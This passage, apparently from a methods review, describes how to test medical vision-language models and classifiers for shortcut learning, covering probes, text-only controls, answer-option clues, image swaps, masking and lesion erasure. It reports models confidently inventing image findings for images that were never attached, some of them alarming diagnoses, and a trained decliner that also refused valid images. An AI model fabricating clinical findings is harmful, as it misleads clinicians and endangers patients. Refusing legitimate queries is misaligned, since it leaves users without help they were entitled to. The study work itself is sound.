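The experiment also shows why a probe can't establish whether a model relies on a cue. Some models encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a tester could not have told them apart from the probe results alone. Yet performance changed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in those given balanced training and 47% in those given biased training.

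The test did not detect a shortcut in a skin model that encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, but changing the age encoding had no significant effect on the unfairness. Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause. The result is closer to inconclusive, because the correlation was −0.177 (p = 0.07), not far from the −0.224 that counted as a detection for effusion.

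Shortcut testing shows whether a shortcut is present, but not how large its effect is. It can also mislead if some subgroups are small or if the factor varied in training barely changes how strongly the model encodes the cue. The greatest practical obstacle is that it requires retraining the model many times, so a hospital can't run it on a finished commercial assistant.

### Comparing patients with and without the cue

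A stratified test needs only the model's outputs and a label for the cue. The tester divides the patients by whether they have a chest tube and calculates performance separately for each group. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) did this with classifiers trained on CheXpert. The AUC was 0.85 when every pneumothorax patient in the test set had a tube, 0.77 when none did, and 0.81 when half did. On NIH images, the corresponding AUCs were 0.81, 0.66 and 0.74.

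None of the comparison patients in that test had a tube, so it could not show whether a tube triggers false alarms. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) recorded tubes in both groups across 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Tubes were present in 75% of patients with a pneumothorax on one side and 13% of those without one. An intermediate version of their algorithm had an AUC of 0.767 for pneumothoraces with a tube and 0.601 for those without. Its AUC was 0.856 when only the pneumothorax patients had tubes, but it could not distinguish the groups at all when only the comparison patients did.

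Pneumothorax size does not explain the gap, since pneumothoraces under 1 cm made up about 40% of the cases both with and without tubes. For the final version, experts outlined every pneumothorax in the training images. Its AUCs were 0.892 with a tube and 0.831 without. The outlines probably helped, although the team had also added images from more hospitals.

The following example uses tube rates close to Rueckel's, but the results are invented. A model reads X-rays from 200 patients with a pneumothorax and 1,000 without:

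| | Tube | No tube | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax found | 141 of 150 (94%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 166 of 200 (83%) |
| Correctly read as no pneumothorax | 78 of 130 (60%) | 826 of 870 (95%) | 904 of 1,000 (90%) |

A sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 90% look respectable, yet the model misses half of the patients whose pneumothorax nobody has treated. The pooled sensitivity is an average weighted by the share of patients with tubes:

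0.75 × 94% + 0.25 × 50% = 83%.

If only a quarter of the pneumothorax patients had tubes, the same model's sensitivity would be 61%. Another model that found 80% of pneumothoraces in both groups would score lower on the original pooled figure, even though it would find 40 of the 50 untreated cases instead of 25. The sensitivity estimate for the untreated group is also imprecise because the group is small. With 25 of 50 cases found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 63%.

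Not every product shows such a gap. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested the commercial program CXR-AID, using CT scans as the reference standard. The program detected 34 of 50 pneumothoraces with a tube (68%) and 42 of 64 without (66%). This is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a true gap of nearly 20 percentage points.

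Human readers can help show whether one group is harder to diagnose. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, unaided readers in one arm of the study found 78.4% of lung opacities in patients with medical devices and 90.2% in those without. The software alone found 100% and 96.7%, respectively. Devices made the task harder for people but not for the software. This difference is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't prove that the software used a shortcut.

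### What saliency maps miss

Saliency maps, the kind of heat map that DeGrave and colleagues used, can expose an obvious cue but are poor at ruling cues out. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) points out that researchers mostly inspect these maps one image at a time and assume that a person could see the cue. Cues such as contrast and sharpness have no single location for a map to highlight.

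A more basic check is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the model learned. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which maps stayed nearly identical after this change, which suggests that the maps were tracing edges in the image. According to *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), maps also locate findings less accurately than radiologists do, and several types fail repeatability tests. A tester can use a map to find a possible cue, but should then test that cue by another method.

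### Cues without labels, and evaluators without tests

The main limitation of all these tests except saliency maps is that someone must name the cue and label it. CheXpert has no labels for chest tubes, so *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) trained a classifier to supply them. The classifier had an AUC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and the study kept only the X-rays with very high or very low classifier scores. This reduces labelling errors but leaves out patients whose tubes are hard to see.

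Pedersen and colleagues relied on automatic tube labels for NIH patients without a pneumothorax. Of five images they inspected, three labelled as having no tube did contain one. The software may also have reported tubes that weren't there, since it found them in 46% of these patients, compared with 13% in Rueckel's hospital. Such errors mix patients with and without tubes, which makes a stratified result hard to interpret.

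Some newer methods can suggest cues that the tester did not think of. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) asked a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays and ranked the visual concepts that influenced it. One of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, but a person still had to recognise it as a shortcut.

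No published study appears to have applied these tests to the image encoder of a medical judge or reward model. Ding and colleagues tested only which answers judges choose. For assistants, *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025) plotted the embeddings of two vision-language models and found that they separated images by body region, but did not establish whether the models' errors began in the encoder. The nearest evidence for an evaluator comes from *ShortKit-ML*, which included MedSigLIP, the medical image encoder that Google developed for MedGemma. RadRef, a report grader that relies mainly on MedGemma, may therefore have access to the same information about sex, age and race, but nobody has shown whether that information changes its grades.

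## Choosing test questions that need the image

A good image encoder is of little use if the assistant answers from the text. Most medical benchmarks pair an image with a question and a list of possible answers, and a model can often pick the right answer without the image. The patient's history may point to the diagnosis, or the correct option may be longer and more carefully worded than the others. Many benchmarks are also public, so their questions and answers may be in the model's training data. A tester therefore has to screen the questions before interpreting the score. The basic tool is a text-only control, which gives a model the same question without the image.

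### How much accuracy survives without the image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Mirage* on four frontier models of the time (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) and six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. They removed the images and left the prompts unchanged. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end of the range.

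The models rarely pointed out that an image was missing. In a separate test, Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about images they had not attached, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed. The models described visual details without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt told them to rely on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations. Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses were skewed towards disease, including melanoma and heart attacks, so a failed upload could produce an alarming report.

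The 70–80% figure needs a correction for guessing. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that is right 70% of the time with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts chance first:

corrected retention = (accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

Asadi and colleagues published enough counts to calculate both versions for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 exam-style questions with five options each:

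| Model | With images | Without images | Plain retention | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Two of the three models still kept more than half of their advantage over chance. The counts for Gemini 3 Pro conflict with the paper's statement that every model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them, since the images added 39.9 points here.

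Training can make text-only accuracy much higher. The same team took a language model with 3 billion parameters that cannot accept images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat all the frontier models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. The radiologists presumably had no such practice with the benchmark's style of question, so the comparison is weak evidence about skill at reading X-rays. But the trained model could evidently infer enough answers from the wording of the questions and options to beat people who could see the images.

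Newer models have the same tendency. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 on specialist exams for doctors and dentists. The models got more useful information from the question than from the image, and did worse on questions where the image mattered most.

Questions within a single benchmark also differ in how much they need the image. In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 2,579 questions in Japanese licensing exams. Proprietary models lost 5.7 points on the questions for physicians and 39.8 points on the questions for public health nurses, a difference that would not be visible in a pooled figure.

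### Omitting the image silently or asking for a guess

A tester can leave out the image without comment, or tell the model that the image is missing and ask for a best guess. Benchmark developers have often used the second method to find questions that don't need an image. When Asadi and colleagues compared the two methods with GPT-5.1, asking for a guess gave lower accuracy on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, GPT-5.1 scored higher in 23 of 30 subjects when the image was left out without comment, and higher in five when it was asked to guess.

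They suggest that a model behaves differently when it assumes an image is there, and can then draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark. The evidence is indirect. The guessing prompt also asked for a reason, and being asked to guess without the image may simply make a model more cautious. Whatever the cause, a model may fail a question when asked to guess and still answer it without the image in an ordinary test, so a screen based on guesses will let some text-solvable questions through.

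Refusals cause the same error. On one set of five-option questions, Gu and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without images because it often declined to choose. More models may soon do this. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten base models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. This cut the rate of unfounded answers from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also refused to answer with some valid images. Declining is safer for patients, but it makes a model unsuitable for screening test questions, because a refusal doesn't show that the text lacks the answer.

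Small details of the prompt can also affect how well a model answers without the image. Gemini 3 Pro's text-only accuracy on two benchmarks rose when the prompt named the benchmark, perhaps because the model had learned patterns in those datasets, or some of their questions, during training.

### Clues in the answer options

To see which part of the text gives the answers away, Wang and colleagues split up 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. These are the average results for 13 configurations of open models:

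| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |
| Chance | about 22% |

Removing the image lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and removing the question lowered it by about 19. The paper's reported averages may be too high, since the 13 open models it lists individually average only about 52% with the full input and 46% without the image. The share of accuracy retained without the image is similar for both sets of averages.

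Wang and colleagues trained a small model on only the answer options and the name of the dataset, and it still beat chance. It reached 38.12% overall, and 57.78% on a benchmark where chance was 20%. The likely reasons are known from exams for people, whose writers tend to make the correct option longer and more precise, and to give away a wrong one with a word such as "never".

The team tested three such clues by having GPT-5.4 make small changes to the options to remove the clues while keeping the same correct answer. Then 17 model configurations answered the original and edited versions 20 times each, with the images.

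| Clue | Repair | Question pairs | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | Lengthen one or two wrong options | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Wrong options contain absolute words such as "always" or "only" | Soften or replace those options | 101 | −3.50 points |
| Only the correct option has a phrase giving a location, direction or similar detail | Reduce the contrast between options | 101 | −4.77 points |

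A repaired question might be harder, for instance because a longer wrong answer sounds more plausible. The models' choices suggest that length itself also mattered. They picked the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. When they received only the options, shortening the correct one made them choose it 6.79 points less often. The effect varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-2B lost 10.7 points after the length repair, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, which is within the margin of error.

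Marks drawn on the image had less effect on most models. Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and similar hints to the answer from 200 images. GPT-5.4's score fell by 0.05 points, although GPT-5.4-mini's fell by 3.55.

### Choosing or writing better questions

A model may be able to answer a question without the image even when clinicians think the image is necessary. Gu and colleagues selected 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) collection, all of which clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text. The text was often no more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options.

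The answer options again seem to have helped the model answer without the image. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's text-only accuracy fell to 20.0%, while its accuracy with the image rose to 90.9%. The original wrong options must have helped, either because a plausible set of alternatives makes the right diagnosis easier to guess or because the model had memorized the question. Shuffling the options lowered text-only accuracy to 32.0%, a drop of only ten questions.

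Clinicians' ratings were more useful for comparing whole benchmarks. Three clinicians judged that most questions from the journal *JAMA* could be answered from the text and that the NEJM questions depended more on the image. Consistent with this, removing the images lowered GPT-5's score by 3.7 points on the *JAMA* questions and 13.3 points on the NEJM questions.

A model's explanation is a poor substitute for these controls. In a manual review, Gu and colleagues found correct answers accompanied by invented image findings. Grading the explanation as well as the answer may still help. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), blank images lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 72.0% to 54.9%, but its reasoning score fell further, from 70.5 to 41.0.

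Another approach is to write questions whose text reveals little about the answer. Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues (2026) used templates to generate 9,000 questions about 1,000 CT and MRI images for *RadImageNet-VQA*. For multiple-choice questions about disease, they chose wrong options that affect the same part of the body and always included "no pathology seen" as an option. Without images, existing models scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. On open-ended questions they scored 2–10%, compared with 11.5–33% on two older radiology benchmarks.

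The evidence from Butsanets and colleagues doesn't fully support their conclusion that their benchmark is free from linguistic shortcuts. Their text-only check used existing models, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on the benchmark's questions could learn shortcuts from them. The model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA had trained on ReXVQA questions. Template questions also contain little of the language that doctors use.

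Even with better questions, a model can still fall back on a default answer. Many of the correct text-only answers were "no pathology seen", which is right whenever the scan is normal. GPT-5 may have done something similar even with the images. It scored 27.5% on whether a scan was abnormal, close to the 28.1% it would have scored by calling every scan normal.

### Filtering out what models can guess

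For benchmarks that already exist, Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean:

1. Run every model in the comparison on the whole benchmark, silently omitting the images.
2. Remove each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, and remove whatever it answers correctly too.
4. Compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

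They applied the filter to three models without the optional step, which left only 23–26% of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with images on MedXpertQA-MM fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. The models' ranking changed on two benchmarks, but the models that swapped places were then only 2.0 and 1.1 points apart on roughly 500 questions each, which is too small to be good evidence of a real difference.

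B-Clean also discards some questions that need the image. If three models guess independently on such a question with five options, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.8³, or 51%, so the filter will remove about half of these questions through luck. With yes-or-no questions, it will remove seven out of eight. Real models tend to make similar guesses, so the losses should be smaller. *MMGist* (2026), a general benchmark, reduces the problem by removing a question only if the average text-only accuracy of five models is above 50%, or above 80% for yes-or-no questions.

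Removing the questions a model guessed correctly also pushes its text-only accuracy below chance. Suppose 1,000 five-option questions all need the image. A model guessing from the text gets about 200 right, and the filter removes those. If it repeats its answers on the remaining 800, its text-only accuracy is 0%, although the questions haven't changed. If adding the image only makes the model guess at random again, its accuracy rises to about 20%, so the image appears to add 20 points even though the model can't read it.

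This makes MedQA-MM hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues built this subset by filtering and repairing questions, and it contains 1,000 of the 4,432 candidates. Models scored 5.21% on the text alone and 12.33% on the options alone, although chance was at least 20% in each of the source benchmarks. With the full question, including the image, they scored 26.59%. That is only slightly better than guessing, even though subtracting the text-only score suggests that the image adds 21 points. On five-option questions, a model that rejected its text-only answer and picked at random from the other four would score about 24% without using the image.

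Filtering for difficulty can also concentrate faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, good models tend to fail the question with or without the image, so the filter keeps it. When medical experts reviewed 70 errors on MedQA-MM, they attributed 29 mainly to the question or its data. Wang and colleagues describe the subset as shortcut-mitigated rather than shortcut-free.

The drop below chance can also occur in models that weren't used for the filtering. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, applied B-Clean to two benchmarks of traffic-accident videos and then tested a different model. Without the video, that model scored 5.0 points below chance on one benchmark and 3.2 points below on the other, presumably because models tend to make the same wrong guesses.

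A low score can have a simpler cause, such as GPT-4o's refusals. In *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), two small models both scored 21.9% without images on a benchmark where chance was 25%, most likely because each kept choosing the same letter. A tester should check the distribution of answers before explaining a score below chance.

### Legitimate use of the text

Some text-only accuracy is legitimate, because doctors also use the patient's history to interpret a scan. Accuracy that comes from the length of the answer options is not, because length has no clinical meaning. In *MedReaMM* (2026), removing the medical record, the images or the captions made models' diagnoses worse. If an assistant will receive the history in practice, a test without it measures a different task.

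High text-only accuracy doesn't prove that a model ignored the image when it had one. A model that is right 80% of the time with images and 70% without might still have used the image on every question, often reaching the diagnosis that the history already suggested. Asadi and colleagues do not claim that models never use images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats the comparison with and without an image only as a proxy, because the output alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the image.

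Xun and colleagues test a model on each question with and without the image, and record whether it is right both times, only with the image, only without it, or neither time. This would distinguish two models that each gain 5 points from images, one because images correct 5% of its answers and the other because they correct 20% and make 15% wrong. When a model is right both times, it remains unclear whether it used the image. Finding out requires changing the image instead of removing it.

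### A screening procedure

A tester can combine these methods in the following order:

1. **Define the task.** Decide what the score should measure and which clinical text the assistant will have in practice. Ask clinicians to mark the questions that should need the image.
2. **Check the form.** Count how often the correct option is the longest, and look for absolute wording, answers printed in the image and arrows that give the answer away. Repair what is safe to repair, and have a clinician confirm that the correct answer still holds.
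3. **Run the controls.** Test several models with the options only, with the question and options, and with the image and options. Omit the image silently, leave out the benchmark's name, repeat each run, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.
4. **Train a guesser.** Train a text-only model on similar questions that are not in the test set, since existing models may miss patterns that training would reveal.
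5. **Flag questions by their average.** Set a threshold above chance for text-only accuracy across models and runs, so that one lucky answer does not remove a good question.
6. **Review both groups.** For each flagged question, decide whether to repair it, remove it or move it to a separate set that tests the use of clinical context. Check the remaining questions for wrong answer keys.
7. **Test the result on new models.** Run the text-only control again with models that played no part in the screening. A score well above chance means that clues remain. A score well below it, once refusals and fixed answers are ruled out, suggests that the filter was too strict.
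8. **Report every score.** Publish the results for the original and screened sets alongside chance and all the controls, and add balanced accuracy for yes-or-no questions.

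## Changing the image to see whether the answer changes

A tester can check whether an assistant used an image by asking the same question about a different image whose correct answer is the opposite. The new image can come from another patient, or the tester can edit the original to remove the finding. If the answer stays the same, the assistant has either ignored the change or misread it.

Removing the image mostly reveals a model's default answer. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced chest X-rays with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Three multimodal models that do use X-rays then answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy was the share of those answered questions for which "no" was correct.

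### Swapping in another patient's X-ray

In their main experiment, published in June 2026, Lotfinia and colleagues put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to eight open-weight systems. Five were vision-language models, two were text-only controls, and the eighth was a set of simple classifiers, one per finding, that used only image features from the RAD-DINO encoder. The swaps covered the 1,852 questions that asked whether a finding was present, but not the 696 that asked whether a sentence from a report was accurate.

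Each question had two swaps. If the original patient had pneumonia, the same-label swap used another patient with pneumonia, and the opposite-label swap used a patient without it. The researchers then calculated three measures from the questions that a system had answered correctly with the original image:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the percentage of correct answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
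- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the percentage that change after the opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), or how much more often answers change when the label changes than when only the patient does.

Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers after the opposite-label swap. It kept 74.3% after the same-label swap, so it changed 25.7% even though the correct answer stayed the same. Its SSP is the difference between the two rates of change, 48.4 − 25.7 = 22.7.

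| System | UAR | OFR | SSP | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO classifiers (image only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the image |
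| Two text-only controls | 100 | 0 | 0 | Ignores the image |

Gemma's SSP differs slightly from the value the formula gives because Gemma declined to answer questions about some of the swapped images. Mistral changed its answers about equally often after either swap, so the changes did not depend on the label. All eight systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital.

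When the correct answer reversed, the four systems that use the image still repeated roughly half of the answers they had originally gotten right. The RAD-DINO classifiers repeated 40.5% even though they receive no text, so they must have misread many of the new X-rays. The vision-language models probably did too, so the share of answers they repeated is probably higher than the share they based on the question alone.

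The SSP therefore depends on both whether a system uses the image and how well it reads it. Each question supplies one replacement image with the finding and one without, and an answer counts in the system's favor whenever it is right for the replacement, so the SSP is the Youden index for the replacement images, expressed as a percentage. A model that used every X-ray but could not recognize the finding would score about zero, as would one that ignored the image.

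A high SSP does not rule out a shortcut either. The model in the earlier example, which only detects chest tubes and has a Youden index of 0.70, would have an SSP of about 70 on pneumothorax questions, far above any system in the table. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement images only on the label for the finding, so devices, other diseases and the view (the direction of the X-ray beam) could differ. On the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, the four SSPs ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 overall. A different mix of questions may explain part of the drop, but some answers may also have depended on the view.

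The averages also hide large differences between findings. The four systems changed 66.7% to 91.6% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation after the opposite-label swap. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2.3% to 5.7%.

Ordinary accuracy gave a misleading ranking. The text-only control, MedGemma-27B-text, scored 55.3% on all the questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%), which both received the X-rays. The control answered "yes" to 92.6% of the questions about findings, so it scored 91.8% on a block of 452 questions where every finding was present and "yes" was always correct. On the 1,976 questions whose answer depends on the image, Gemma beat the control by 10.4 points in balanced accuracy, Qwen by 7.7 and MedGemma-1.5-4B by only 4.6.

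Most of the labels came from software that reads radiology reports, and wrong labels lower the SSP. If a share *a* of the images labelled positive and a share *b* of those labelled negative are wrong, and the model's errors are unrelated to the labelling errors, then

measured SSP = true SSP × (1 − *a* − *b*).

If 10% of each group were mislabelled, a perfect reader would score 80, but the true error rates are unknown. For edema (fluid in the lungs), the researchers had to count "uncertain" labels as negative because the dataset had too few definite negatives.

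### Covering the region a radiologist marked

To test whether answers depended on the relevant part of the image, Lotfinia and colleagues used the 452 questions for which a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. They blacked out the box, then separately blacked out a region of the same size elsewhere, usually at the mirror-image position on the other side of the chest. The second mask controls for the effect of putting a black rectangle on an X-ray.

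| System | Correct answers changed, marked region covered | Changed, matched region covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5% | 15.3% | 18.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8% | 9.6% | 19.8 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5% | 13.5% | 4.0 points |
| RAD-DINO classifiers | 6.3% | 2.8% | 3.5 points |

The RAD-DINO classifiers followed the label best in the swaps, but the masks affected them least. They may have relied on cues outside the box, or on legitimate signs there, since edema often affects both lungs. Two radiologists also reviewed 120 of the boxes, and one judged that only 58 covered the main site of the finding, the other only 47. Even a good box can leave a clue, since a black rectangle fitted to an enlarged heart still shows roughly how wide the heart is. This might be why covering the heart changed only 1.0% of the RAD-DINO answers and 3.0% of Qwen's.

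Radiologists also viewed the same masked images. On 100 X-rays with a finding, covering the marked region changed 38.4% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13.3% of another's, compared with 20.5% to 27.7% for the three vision-language models that use the image. The radiologists were told to judge from the rest of the image when a rectangle hid the relevant area, and often they could, so an answer that stays the same after masking is not necessarily a shortcut.

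On a balanced set of 200 original images, the same two radiologists were more accurate than all eight systems, scoring 86.0% and 82.0% against 50.0% to 73.0%. The systems that use the image reported a finding in 40% to 49% of the patients who did not have it. The comparison is not quite even, because the radiologists viewed the images at 512 by 512 pixels and the systems received them at 224 by 224. On a second set of 80 X-rays, all with a finding, LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by always answering "yes", while the three radiologists scored between 58.8% and 81.3%.

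Confidence did not help identify the answers that depended on the marked region. Gemma's average confidence was 97.9% for correct answers that changed under the mask and 99.7% for those that did not. For Qwen, the figures were 82.3% and 93.5%. Less certain answers are presumably easier to change, so a hospital that accepted only high-confidence answers would tend to keep those that did not depend on the marked region.

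### Erasing the lesion

Swapping the image changes everything in it, and a black rectangle doesn't resemble anything in a normal scan. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tried to change only the lesion by using inpainting, in which software fills a selected region with plausible tissue based on its surroundings. Their test set, MedScope-Bench, has 507 cases from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT; 219 have a lesion that an expert outlined and 288 have none.

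Inpainting can leave traces, and a model might respond to those instead of the missing lesion. For each erasure, the team therefore made a control edit, using the same tool to fill a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image while leaving the lesion intact. A model "denies" a lesion if it answers "absent" or refers the case without deciding. The evidence sensitivity gap (ESG) is

ESG = share of erased images denied − share of control-edited images denied.

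Suppose four imaginary models each answer questions about 100 lesions:

| Behavior | Denied after erasure | Denied after control edit | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "present" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Depends fully on the lesion | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Depends on the lesion some of the time | 50 | 15 | 0.35 |

The ESG has to be read alongside accuracy on images with lesions, since a model could avoid reporting erased lesions by rarely reporting anything. Gurram and colleagues ran nine commercial models in October and November 2026. These are the results for five of them:

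| Model | Correct on images with a lesion | Reported an erased lesion | Reported a finding on unedited lesion-free images | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

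The nine models reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images with the lesion erased. Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash were almost equally accurate on images with a lesion, but the rates at which they reported the finding on erased images differed by 20 percentage points. A cautionary prompt, more reasoning or higher image resolution did not solve the problem in the three models that the team tested further.

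The wording of the question also affected how often the nine models reported erased polyps, from 26.9% when asked about a polyp to 52.4% when asked about any abnormality. The broader question is a poorer test because the image may contain another abnormality, which would make "yes" correct.

All nine models would have passed a test that only removed the image. When Gurram and colleagues replaced 183 lesion images with a plain grey one, no model reported a finding, and each asked for a better image. Something left in the erased images, such as the surrounding tissue, an instrument or part of the lesion, therefore prompted the models to report a lesion. Asadi and colleagues, by contrast, had found that frontier models often described images that nobody had attached. The difference may come from the instructions, since Gurram and colleagues explicitly allowed a model to request a better image.

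### Whether the lesion was really gone

A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who is also an author, read a sample of the images without knowing which ones the team had edited. They still called the finding present on 16 of 36 erasures made with the main tool, which exceeded the limit the study had set.

The nine models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%) on the 20 erasures that the specialists accepted, and 64.6% of the time on the 16 that they rejected. The headline figures therefore include some correct readings of lesions that the software had not fully removed.

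Ordinary false alarms probably account for more of it. The nine models reported a finding on an average of about 23.5% of the unedited lesion-free images, around 20 points lower than on accepted erasures. This comparison is rough because some lesion-free images show different parts of the body. In an earlier round with two trainee doctors, neither called the finding present on 10 of the erasures, and the models reported it on 26% of those, close to their usual false-alarm rate. The evidence suggests that answers persist after a convincing erasure, but it rests on very few images and one specialist per type of scan. More radiologists are now reading the set.

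Filling in a lesion can also leave its secondary signs behind, such as the tissue a brain tumor has pushed aside or the shadow a breast mass can cast on ultrasound. A model that still answers "present" because of these signs is using medical evidence. This method is even less suitable for diffuse disease, which an outline can't fully enclose, or for a pneumothorax, which doctors recognize partly by the edge of the collapsed lung.

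### When the output is a report

Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a report contains many statements, and each may depend on a different part of the image. In *SHOVIR*, Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues (2026) covered diseased regions in two collections of chest X-rays and checked how the reports from eight vision-language models changed. They call it a direct shortcut when a model still reports a finding after its visible evidence has been covered, and a contextual shortcut when a model stops reporting a finding that is still visible because other diseases that accompany it have been covered.

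The amount of shortcut behavior varied widely between models and datasets, and the models that wrote the best reports did not always rely most on the right regions. The cautions about other masks apply here too. Radiologists also use one finding to interpret another, so it isn't always an error when a model's answer changes with the context.

A model's report can also change when it reads the same image twice, so *Closing the Perception-Report Gap in Chest CT Reporting through Autoregressive Finding Decisions* (2026) compared readings of masked scans with second readings of unchanged ones. The researchers divided each CT scan into six consecutive portions and masked one at a time. Of the reports that had correctly mentioned an enlarged heart, 39.5% no longer did when the third portion was masked, compared with 0.4% when the model reread the unchanged scan. The reports that still mentioned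 it may have relied on parts of the heart in neighboring portions.

Editing can also add a disease, as *RoentMod* does by inserting a chosen finding into a real chest X-ray. These edits shifted existing classifiers' predictions for every disease tested, including those that had not been added. Some diseases occur together, but adding one disease should not make a classifier much more likely to predict an unrelated one that isn't visible.

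### Training a model to depend on the image

Gurram and colleagues used similar edited images to train MedScope-4B, a version of the open model Qwen3.5-4B. In the main test, MedScope-4B reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions and was correct on 84.9% of the images with a lesion. Its ESG was 0.758, compared with 0.338 for the original model and 0.470 for the best commercial model. The team had tried earlier versions on the same test and changed the training in response, so these figures may overstate its performance.

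The model might have learned to detect editing. A version trained on erasures without control edits reported 43.2% of intact lesions as absent after an unfamiliar tool had edited another part of the image. Adding control edits to the training reduced this to 16.0%.

The team also varied how much of the lesion it removed. An early version of MedScope-4B called 4.2% of lesions absent after a control edit far from the lesion, 7.0% after the lesion was erased and pasted back, 19.6% after half of it was erased, and 86.7% after all of it was erased. Its answers therefore depended mostly on the lesion. Traces of editing may also have contributed, because the final model was more likely to still report a lesion when the erasure was hardest to detect as an edit. However, those erasures may also have left more of the lesion visible.

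The improvement did not carry over to ordinary images. The team collected 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, each pair from the same video, with a polyp in one frame and none in the other. A model's score was the share of polyp-free frames in which it said there was no polyp, minus the share of polyp frames in which it said the same. MedScope-4B scored 0.243, the same as its base model, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.466.

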